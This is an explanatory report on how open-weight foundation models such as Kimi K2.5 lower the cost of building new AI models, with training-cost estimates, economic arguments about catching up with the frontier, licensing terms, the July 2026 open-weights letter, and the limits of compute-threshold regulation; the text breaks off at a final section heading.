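# Open-weight foundation models as a starting point for new AI labs: development costs and safety oversight

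## What a new lab gets when it downloads a model

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released Composer 2, a model specialised for programming. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had trained and posted online for anyone to download.

Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model. A large language model is an enormous collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which hold most of what the model has learned (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). American labs generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers, so customers can use the models through an app but never hold a copy. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model, change it and build a product on it. The upstream developer is the organisation that trained and released the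 weights. A downstream developer, such as Cursor, modifies them and deploys the result, which is called a derivative model.

### The stages of building a model

A developer starts by collecting web pages, code, scientific papers and other text, removing duplicates and junk, and deciding how much of each kind to use. AI models now generate a good part of this text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, puts the synthetic part of its training text at about 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process.

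The next stage is pretraining, in which a model with untrained weights learns to predict the next token. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for each token, and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes most of the compute, so trial and error at full size is impractical. The K2 Team therefore used small experiments to make the main choices beforehand. It fitted a rule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) across model sizes, and picked the data mix by predicting how a full-size model would score.

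Continued pretraining trains a model further in the same way, but on a smaller and more carefully selected body of text. Developers who do this to their own model often call it mid-training. The K2 Team trained its model on another 1.9 trillion tokens at this stage, about an eighth of the amount used in the initial pretraining, with an emphasis on long documents, reasoning and code. It also increased the length of text the model could handle at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. A downstream developer uses continued pretraining to adapt a general model to one field.

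Post-training then turns a predictor of text into an assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The order varies. The K2 Team trained five specialist models by reinforcement learning, in areas such as search and tool use, merged their weights into one model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning to fill the gaps. Cursor did a short round of fine-tuning, then a long round of reinforcement learning.

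Evaluation runs alongside all of this, and serving, the business of running the finished model for users, follows it.

Downloading a model replaces the first two stages entirely. Its effect on the other stages depends on which checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, the upstream developer has published. Strictly, a base model is a checkpoint saved before post-training. It continues text and has had little training in following or refusing instructions. A post-trained checkpoint already behaves like an assistant, in the ways its upstream developer trained it to. (Labs also use "base model" loosely for whatever model they started from, as Cursor does with Kimi K2.5.) Several products can be built from the same pretrained weights. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen,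 2026).

| Stage | Starting from a base checkpoint | Starting from a post-trained checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | No work left | No work left |
| Pretraining | No work left | No work left |
| Continued pretraining | Only for a new field | Only for a new field |
| Supervised fine-tuning | All of it | Only for new tasks or manners |
| Reinforcement learning | All of it | Only for new tasks or manners |
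| Evaluation | All of it | Again after every change |
| Serving | All of it | All of it |

The work in the lower rows can be extensive. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes what Cursor did after choosing Kimi K2.5 as its starting point. The choice itself required testing each candidate's coding knowledge and how well it predicted Cursor's own code. For reinforcement learning, the team ran practice tasks on a platform that can manage hundreds of thousands of isolated virtual machines in a single cluster. It also kept a shadow copy of its product's servers so that the model would train with the tools it would later use. The team wrote its own benchmark from its engineers' real sessions because it considered public tests a poor guide. The median task in Cursor's benchmark changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public ones. The team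 also trained extra layers from scratch to make the model answer faster.

Pretraining accounts for most of the cost of K2-Horizon, but how much a lab saves by downloading a model also depends on how much further training it does. A lab that changes little saves nearly all of the development cost. By contrast, Cursor's product page, *Composer*, attributes 85% of the compute behind the later Composer 2.5 to the company's own additional training, though it doesn't give the underlying counts.

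### Open weights, open source and licences

Most of these models are not open source, although people often call them that. For a lab that wants to understand its starting point, an open-source model is one that comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them supplies the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for.

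Some releases include more. *Olmo 3* (2025) came with every stage, checkpoint and piece of data that led to the finished model, which its developers call the model flow. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss project, also has open data and code. K2-Horizon comes with 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and the logs of 58 training runs. Models released this way can now compete with other open-weight models. The K2 Team compared its largest model with four from around the same time and placed it first or second on most tests of coding and agent work, with expert-level science as the main weakness.

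A lab that has a model's intermediate checkpoints, not just its final weights, can choose which one to train further. When the K2 Team trained its two mid-sized small models to write code, it got better results starting from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics than from the mid-trained one.

A model's licence determines what a lab may do with it. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as of January 2026. About 61% carried permissive licences, mostly the software licences Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let recipients use, modify and redistribute the work with few conditions. Only 21% had an acceptable-use policy, which lists prohibited uses. Chae and colleagues argue that such policies fit badly with permissive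 licences, because a licence that has already granted unconditional use leaves little legal room to forbid particular uses.

The strongest weights now tend to come with commercial conditions. Moonshot's terms have tightened, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) showed. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large products display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells models as a service and whose group revenue passes $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 or anything derived from it. Use inside a company stays free, as the blog Interconnected points out, but the threshold is so low that almost every cloud platform reselling models will cross it. Going by the wording, a new lab that sold access to its own K3 derivative would probably cross it too, once it had some success. Even the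 Composer 2 case was less of a free download than it looks, because Moonshot's statement on the launch, reproduced by Willison (2026), describes Cursor's access through the hosting company Fireworks AI as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

### What stays behind

The original developer usually doesn't release the training data, which causes problems as soon as a new lab starts continued pretraining. A model trained only on new text tends to lose old abilities, and a standard remedy is to mix in some of its original training data. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025), a report on an earlier fully open model, gives this as a reason for publishing the data mix, since labs without it have to guess. The team also suspects that reinforcement learning results vary so much between studies because researchers cannot see what the base model was trained on.

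The download also leaves out the developer's record of failed experiments, which may be worth more than the code. Cursor's engineers found that a faster, approximate form of division in one low-precision number format ruined training after roughly a hundred steps of reinforcement learning. The K2 Team found that a recipe for teaching mathematics made its smallest model's outputs lose their variety, and solved the problem by alternating mathematics with coding. On K2-V2, learning stalled once the learning rate fell below 1% of its peak, so the team changed the schedule mid-run. These three findings are public, but the K2 Team writes that developers seldom disclose the data, intermediate states and decisions behind open-weight models. A new lab without experienced staff will pay to rediscover many such things.

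A new lab also needs hardware to run the model. The K3 weights alone fill 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that such shortages are part of the appeal of open weights for a Chinese lab under American chip controls, because other companies' data centres end up serving the model. A new lab that runs the model itself has to provide that capacity. In a survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, developers named infrastructure and computing costs as an obstacle more often than any other, at 27%.

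### Who has released weights, and how good they are

Meta did much to popularise open-weight language models when it released LLaMA in 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew far wider attention with R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that it published on 20 January 2025 under a licence allowing free reproduction and broad reuse, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many. By that summer, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering developers hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. American companies release weights too. Nvidia has its Nemotron family, the start-up Thinking Machines published its first model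 in July, and OpenAI and Google offer open-weight families while keeping their best systems closed. After several years of unremarkable closed models, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, in December, according to Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro as the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026 and Ergo as the strongest American one. A closed model on public sale had first matched K3.1 Pro's score on a common index 93 days before that date, and Ergo's 177 days before. On the day each model's weights came out, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for K3, 64 for K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. These figures show no clear, steady narrowing. The research organisation Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average gap of about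 four months since January 2026. Both measures somewhat understate the gap, since the leading companies have stronger systems that they have not released.

### Three claims, and the difficulty for oversight

The claim that starting from a free model only a few months old makes AI development cheap could mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

It could mean that a *useful model* has become cheaper to make. A lab that starts with a downloaded model would then pay less to reach a given standard on given tasks than it would have paid without one.

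Open-weight models could have made research cheaper, including research towards general AI. Research consists largely of trials, many of which fail. A lab that downloads a model still has to pay for its trials, but the model can make some of them worth running. The K2 Team argues that researchers learn little from experiments on reasoning when the base model is weak, so a strong free base model should help anyone studying post-training. It helps much less with questions about pretraining, because the model's developer has already made the interesting choices.

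Or it could mean that *the frontier*, the level of the strongest models at a given date, has become cheaper to reach. This is the most demanding claim, because the frontier moves. A lab that downloads the best open weights starts where the leading closed models were some months ago, and has to catch up while those models keep improving.

What a new lab gets when it downloads a model matters for safety because existing oversight relies on the size of the training run. The EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law require disclosure of safety risks mainly for models above a compute threshold, which Chae and colleagues give as 10^25 operations for the EU and 10^26 for California. Voluntary commitments have come mostly from the largest developers. This approach made sense because, if a dangerous model takes an enormous training run, the organisations that need watching are few, rich and easy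 to find. As long as they host their own models, they can also see misuse and stop it.

With open weights, a downstream developer can have a very capable model without doing an enormous training run. Chae and colleagues note that the upstream developer that trained the model often has no practical way to monitor or correct what others do with the weights. It also cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

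## Economic arguments that entry has become cheaper, and the replies

The argument that open weights let small labs do research towards general AI rests on three claims. The first is that capable pretrained models are free. The second is that the remaining research lies in later training stages and new methods, which cost less than pretraining. The third is that results found at modest scale carry over to larger models.

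In the fullest version of this argument, Chen, Parker and colleagues argue in *Thomson* that a wide range of institutions could reach frontier performance by training open-weight models further. Their team at Thomson Reuters, the legal and news publisher, tried something like this with at most three dozen engineers and scientists and no more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips. It started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and aimed mainly at legal, tax and journalistic work. The finished model averaged 78.5% over a broad set of tests, compared with 73.0% for the Qwen model and 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best closed model in that comparison.

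The final training run cost less than $450,000, about 1% of the $40 million that Chen and colleagues estimate for the whole development, most of which went on reusable research, infrastructure and experiments. Their broad comparison left out Claude Fable 5, which generally scored above both Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own benchmarks, as Krywko reported. The coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%, while Kimi K3 scored 66.8%. Together, these results are good evidence that a useful professional model has become cheaper to make, but they are much less encouraging for a lab that wants its model to help with AI research, where so much of the work is programming.

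### Is the remaining research cheap?

Several founders of new labs believe the interesting work now comes after pretraining. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann of the start-up Prime Intellect argue that every AI company should become a research lab and use post-training to fit models to its own product. They say reinforcement learning lets a company with a little expert data and some compute get more out of that data.

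Periodic Labs, founded in 2025 by Liam Fedus from OpenAI and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk from Google DeepMind, applies the idea to physics and chemistry. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, Fedus calls the pretrained model behind ChatGPT a "raw substrate" that later training made useful. Periodic wants to replace the usual automatic graders with a laboratory. A robot mixes and heats powders, instruments measure the resulting material, and the measurement becomes the reward. Contrary Research adds that the company plans to mid-train on its own simulations and experiments, including the failures that scientists rarely publish. Nearly everything new in this plan happens after pretraining, so a free base model would help. Even so, Periodic raised $300 million in its first round, and it has to pay for a physical laboratory as well as computing.

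OpenAI's history also suggests that much can be done without a new base model. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, the company used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months all its gains came from post-training and reinforcement learning. But those gains required far more compute for reinforcement learning, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems and can scale that stage again. Base Labs' *Our research agenda* also warns that closed labs can spend billions of dollars a year on reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks and checkers from which a model learns. Base Labs belongs to a company that hosts models and is building a shared supply of such data, so it has a reason to stress the shortage. Still, a small lab seems unlikely to match that spending unless it picks a narrow field.

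Some well-funded newcomers have chosen to pretrain their own models. Thinking Machines trained its first model, Inkling, from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. Reflection AI, which warns that a handful of organisations could lock everyone else out through capital, compute and talent, built its own platform for training very large models. But both companies want to supply open models to others, so their choice is little evidence of whether an existing open-weight model would be an adequate starting point for a lab with a different aim.

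### Do small results carry over?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), argued for modest experiments. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom, ran on two graphics processors. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment, which Sutskever guessed would equal about two of today's processors. He also argued that the gap between SSI's budget and its rivals' is smaller than it looks, because the rivals spend so much on serving customers and developing products.

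His host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel asked how SSI would know which of fifty ideas was the next transformer. He cited estimates that OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised. Sutskever replied that OpenAI divides this money among many lines of work, and that a lab doing something different doesn't need the largest scale to prove its point.

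I think Patel's objection survives the reply.

AlexNet and the transformer are ideas that worked, so they don't show how much it cost to sort them from the ones that didn't. Free weights help with part of this, because a lab can try a new post-training method on a far larger model than it could have trained. A new architecture or pretraining method still needs new training runs. Sutskever accepted that more compute helps in building the best system, especially when everyone is working in the same paradigm. He argues that research is affordable, which can be true even if building a frontier model is not. A lab with $3 billion is also small only by comparison with OpenAI.

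### Epoch AI's asymmetry test

Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines whether labs with little compute can keep up by using it better. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a new technique doubles the efficiency of every lab, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. A shortcut closes the gap only if it helps labs with little compute much more than labs with a lot.

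Labs with less money can try to catch up by inventing better methods. Scarcity can encourage this, and DeepSeek has produced several efficient techniques. A rich lab may also be more cautious, since a failed gamble in a huge training run is expensive. But testing whether a method works at scale takes compute, and experiments already account for most of AI labs' compute spending. Some inventions, such as the transformer, save proportionally more in larger runs. Rich labs can also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI thinks innovation probably favours the rich labs, if it favours either side.

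Copying looks more promising. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Yet even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving its own models in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not eliminated their research costs. Well-funded labs can copy too, most easily from competitors that publish their models.

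Copying may be more lopsided than this. In *How open model ecosystems compound*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that Chinese labs save one another money by publishing detailed reports, because their peers can skip some of the same experiments. Closed labs also read these reports, but they are some months ahead and so learn less from them. Lambert sees limits to the sharing, because companies often turn open tools into better private versions and nobody has published a complete recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

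The remaining route is learning from stronger models, mainly by distillation, and here Epoch AI does find an advantage for poorer labs. It guesses that such a lab could reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, or use far less still if it cares about only a few skills. But a much smaller model cannot learn everything its teacher can do, and distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use. The leading labs could keep their best models private. Reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to require a lab to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

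Epoch AI concludes that the three routes together probably don't make up for a tenfold gap, though they could, especially after a big algorithmic breakthrough. It also expects the leading labs to gain from running more of the best AI on their own research. There were signs of this by the summer. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) mentions that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with Claude Code and that OpenAI used its Sol model to cut its serving costs by 20%. It also mentions that Kimi K3 designed a chip, so the benefit isn't confined to labs with closed models.

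Downloading a rival's weights is not one of Epoch AI's three routes, but it easily passes the same test, because Kimi K3 is worth a lot to a lab that has no model and little to OpenAI. However, the download only brings the newcomer roughly level with Moonshot, which is itself short of compute. To go further, the newcomer has to innovate, copy or distil like everyone else.

### The argument from diminishing returns

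Epoch AI treats a tenfold compute gap as a serious handicap. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) of MIT FutureTech, a group that studies progress in computing, argue that such gaps will eventually matter very little. They use "meek" to describe models built or run on a small budget.

Their argument starts from a standard scaling law. A language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as training compute C rises:

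L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute removes the 1.7 part. Halving the rest takes nearly 90 times as much compute, so each further improvement takes far more compute than the last.

Now take two developers who each begin with $1,000 for a training run. One always spends $1,000, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Both benefit from better chips, which give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make the same computing go 2.8 times as far. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9 times a year and the large one's about 14 times. If C₀ is the compute that both start with, the difference in loss after t years is:

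ΔL = 1070 × [(3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the large developer's lead grows for a while and then fades. With these numbers, the formula gives a peak a little over three years after the start, although Murray gives roughly five years in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*. With an older scaling law, the peak comes at about ten years. Lynch told Murray that companies should think of scale as a short-term strategy.

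The same growth rates explain why a capability is cheaper to repeat than to reach first. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $26 million in a year and less than $2 million in three years. Published methods, staff who change jobs and distillation can bring the price down faster, and an open-weight release brings it down to the cost of a download. The leader has to keep spending more to stay ahead, and followers save money only on capabilities the leader has already reached.

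Gundlach and colleagues' argument depends heavily on its assumptions. They assume that both developers learn from the same fixed body of human text, and say they are uncertain what happens when models learn by reinforcement learning or from synthetic data, as the leading ones now do. They also assume that everyone shares the progress in chips and algorithms. Their data are mixed. Among models sold at a similar low price, the gap to the best model on a knowledge test has narrowed, but among models of a given size it seems to have stayed the same or widened.

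The group has since narrowed its claim. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly. On a measure that has no upper limit and grows reasonably regularly, the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow.

The length of task that a model can complete is one measure with no upper limit. Suppose a task has many steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that errs on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while a model that errs on 0.1% has an even chance of finishing one of about 693. The second model can do tasks ten times as long, even though the two models' scores on a test of single steps are nearly the same, at 99% and 99.9%.

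Research towards general AI looks more like the long task than the single step, so diminishing returns are unlikely to bring a small lab to the frontier. But Fogelson and colleagues point out that some harms from misuse depend on a fixed threshold, such as whether a model can guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Once cheap models pass that threshold, the lead of the best models matters less. Small developers could therefore become a safety concern well before they become serious competitors. The timing is uncertain because gaps can widen before they close, and innovations that leading companies keep secret would slow everyone else down.

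### When does openness pay?

A new lab can start from free weights only if somebody keeps releasing them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) presents a formal model of the decision to release weights. In its two-period setup, an incumbent developer supplies a foundation model to a deployer, which adapts it into a product and pays a fee for each unit of use. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival model at a low fee.

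The incumbent moves first. It chooses a high or a low fee and a level of openness, η, which covers access to weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. The deployer then decides how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model, and more effort means a better product and more use. In the second period the deployer can stay or switch. Its costs are:

- **Adapting the incumbent's model in period 1:** cQ² / (1 + η)
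- **Switching to the entrant in period 2:** cQ² / [(1 + η)(1 + η′)]
- **Staying with the incumbent in period 2:** cQ² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η′)]

c sets the general cost of adaptation, Q₁ is the effort made in period 1, and η′ is the openness of whichever model the deployer uses in period 2. The incumbent's early openness lowers the first two costs. This encourages use today but also makes leaving easier, because the deployer can reuse public tools and configurations with the rival model. The deployer's reason to stay is its experience with the incumbent's particular model, which has value k. The deployer stays if kQ₁ is at least η.

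This gives the incumbent three options. It can *harvest* by charging a high fee with full openness and accepting that the deployer will leave. It can *defend* its position by keeping the high fee and restricting openness. Or it can *dominate* by charging a low fee, so that the deployer uses the model heavily and gains enough experience to stay despite fairly high openness. The table applies the formulas to values from Xu and colleagues' illustrations: revenue of 5 per unit of use, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, c = 1 and a maximum openness of 1.5.

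| Value of experience (k) | Best strategy | Fee in period 1 | Openness in period 1 | Adaptation effort in period 1 | Model used in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | Entrant's |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Incumbent's |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | Incumbent's |

Openness falls and then rises as experience becomes more valuable. A law that required full openness could therefore backfire. In the bottom row, the incumbent could no longer keep the deployer, so it would switch to the high fee. Adaptation effort in the first period would drop from 5.42 to 3.13, and total welfare over both periods would fall by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. The trap is narrow with these numbers, since the same law would raise welfare at k = 0.25. It can also disappear if the deployer's experience is useful with other models.

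Xu and colleagues find similar complications with other interventions. A merger between the incumbent and the deployer removes the fee but ties the product to one model, so it helps when experience is valuable but can do harm otherwise. A subsidy for using models can lead the incumbent to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and become less open.

The economic model fits a company like Alibaba, which releases weights and also sells hosted access to them. It fits less well when a lab runs downloaded weights on its own machines and pays no fee. It also takes the underlying ability of the foundation models as given, so it applies to the cost of useful products and much less to research or the frontier.

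### Why firms release weights, and whether they will continue

A company that releases its weights can still charge for other things. Kyle Chan told Krywko that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and access through its own interface after others start hosting Kimi K3. Chan also thinks wide adoption gives Moonshot influence it couldn't get with its own limited hardware. According to Tunguz's *What does a bare-bones pickup truck have in common*, Thinking Machines gives Inkling away and charges customers to adapt it on its Tinker platform. Nvidia perhaps has the simplest motive, since more models mean more demand for chips.

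These motives can change quickly. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and a paid interface, without downloadable weights. Epoch AI notes that the company still planned to offer open versions "eventually". That same month, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving further towards closed releases, although Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 150,000 published derivatives by August 2026, according to a Hugging Face count that Xu and colleagues cite. Baidu, by contrast, opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success with R1.

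Open releases may be hard to sustain, according to Lambert's analysis. Users of open-source software share the cost of improving it by finding bugs and adding features. With open models, the developer bears almost the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to other companies. Lambert thinks Chinese labs are unlikely to save money by sharing a single base model, because each lab keeps adjusting its model to its own hardware, data and infrastructure. He expects that open models will eventually need a consortium to pay for them. On Interconnects AI he also described the leading Chinese open labs as "heavily resource limited", with no immediate way to scale up training as the big American labs do.

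If more companies keep their flagship models closed, new labs will still have the weights already released. An ageing base model may be good enough for a legal assistant for quite some time, but a lab that hopes to reach the frontier would need newer weights much sooner.

### The July 2026 letter

The American debate over these releases reached a critical point on 24 July 2026 with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Four days earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, news had broken that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, increase competition and protect customers from dependence on one supplier. They accept that developers lose control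 of weights after release, but they oppose "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a normal technique but condemn unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models.

None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Many stood to gain from open models. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware, and companies such as Replit and Perplexity build products on top of models. By 2 August the list had grown to 235, according to Willison, and it came to include cloud companies, Periodic Labs, Prime Intellect and Lambert's own Interconnects AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business model can help predict its position. This fits most of the list but not Google and OpenAI, which signed within days despite selling mostly closed models.

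The signatories want the government to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets and tools. They also recommend keeping "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using efficient, specialised models for everything else. These recommendations, which bear most directly on the cost of entry, make a strong case for cheaper products but hardly suggest that free weights are enough for a new lab to reach the frontier.

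Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called instead for keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stopping industrial-scale distillation and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since cheap open models could reduce what it can charge. The testing proposal would still cover a new lab that had never done a large training run, if its model was capable enough.

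## Cost records: what a borrowed base saves and what remains to be paid

How much a lab saves by downloading a model depends on what the model cost to train, which developers rarely publish. But Moonshot has published the size of Kimi K2.5 and the amount of data it was trained on, which is enough for a rough estimate of the training cost.

### The price of Kimi K2.5

The usual formula for training compute is:

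C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of operations (FLOP) used in training, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token, so N is about 32 billion.

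Moonshot trained the model in two long stages. According to *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the company first pretrained a text-only model with 32.6 billion active parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens. In *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the team describes training it on another 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, then on 500 billion and finally 200 billion tokens that included long documents and videos. This gives:

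- **Kimi K2:** 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- **The further training for K2.5:** 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.7 trillion ≈ 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is about 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot also trained the image encoder on a separate trillion tokens, but this adds well under 1% because the encoder is so small. The formula leaves out some of the extra computation that very long documents require. The estimate also excludes Moonshot's own post-training, which could matter if the company did a lot of it.

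Converting this into money requires a speed and a price. Nvidia's H100 chip can in theory do 989 trillion operations a second in the usual 16-bit number format, but real training runs reach only a fraction of that. About 35% is a realistic figure, calculated from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model. The company used 2.664 million GPU-hours to pretrain a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. It used the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on the same chip. DeepSeek's engineers also did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, so a less skilled team could easily do worse.

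At 35%, the two stages of Kimi K2.5 take about 4.9 million GPU-hours. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The total would be about $13 million at the first price and $17 million at the second. The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 list price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, which would bring the total to $22 million. An unsigned analysis by Synopticon Research gives a total of only $8.8 million. A new lab would therefore have to pay on the order of ten million dollars to repeat the training, and probably somewhat more at current prices. What Moonshot paid may differ a good deal from this.

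Chip prices have been rising, so a lab saves more by downloading a base model but also pays more for all the work that follows. SemiAnalysis put the increase in H100 rents at 40% in *The Great GPU Shortage*, published when Kimi K2.5 was still new. It named the popularity of open models such as Kimi K2.5 and fundraising by new labs among the causes. The labs that benefit from free weights are therefore also bidding against one another for the chips they need to improve them.

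### Cursor's own training

In a post on 20 March 2026, reproduced by Dataconomy, Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on Composer 2 went into the base model, which Moonshot trained. If the base took 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP, the total was about 2.4 × 10^25, and Cursor's part was about 1.8 × 10^25.

Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Cursor puts its own share of the compute at 85%. That leaves 15% for the base and implies a total of about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, including 3.5 × 10^25 from Cursor. According to the blog Build Fast with AI, Cursor's chart attributes 7.5% each to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. The two stages are also almost equal in the estimate above, so Cursor probably calculated the base in much the same way.

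At the H100 speed and price used earlier, Cursor's own training would have cost about $40 million for Composer 2 and $76 million for Composer 2.5. That is three times what it saved on the first model and nearly six times what it saved on the second. These figures are rough because Cursor trained Composer 2 on the newer B300, which does far more arithmetic per hour. But according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), the B300 also rented for $10.85 an hour in late November, about four times the H100 price.

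The FLOP totals are also rough because it is unclear how Cursor counted reinforcement learning. Pretraining only trains the model on existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts, at about 2N operations per token, and then trains on them, at about 6N. A lab could therefore report either 6N or 8N per token, depending on whether it counts generation. The model also generates one token at a time, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If Cursor compared chip hours rather than operations, reinforcement learning would look much larger relative to pretraining.

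There is some reason to suspect that Cursor compared chip time. At 6N per token, 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would mean training on about 94 trillion tokens, three times as much as Moonshot used in both stages together. Even at 8N it would be 70 trillion, which is a very large amount for a model that specialises in one kind of work. If so, the FLOP totals here are too high, perhaps by a lot, but the dollar estimates would be affected less because customers rent chips by the hour. The ambiguity matters more for regulation than for accounting, since the EU's threshold of 10^25 counts operations.

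The multiple is slightly uncertain too. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger described the company's training as "a 4× scale-up". Synopticon Research points out that this could mean the total compute was four times the base model's, or that Cursor added four times the base model's compute to it. Robinson's "quarter" fits the first reading. On the second, the base would be a fifth of the total, and Composer 2 would have taken about 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

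### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

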